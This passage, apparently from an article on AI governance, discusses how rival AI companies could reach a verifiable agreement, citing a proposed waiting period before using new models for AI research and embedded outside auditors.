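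A lasting agreement would need a response that rivals can accept and verify. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training their most advanced new models before using them for AI research. If all of them complied, each would lose some speed but keep its position relative to the others. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify measurements on models that outsiders cannot otherwise access. In the example, each company prefers the agreement only as long as it believes the other is keeping it, so an indicator that both accept is of little use without auditors they both trust.
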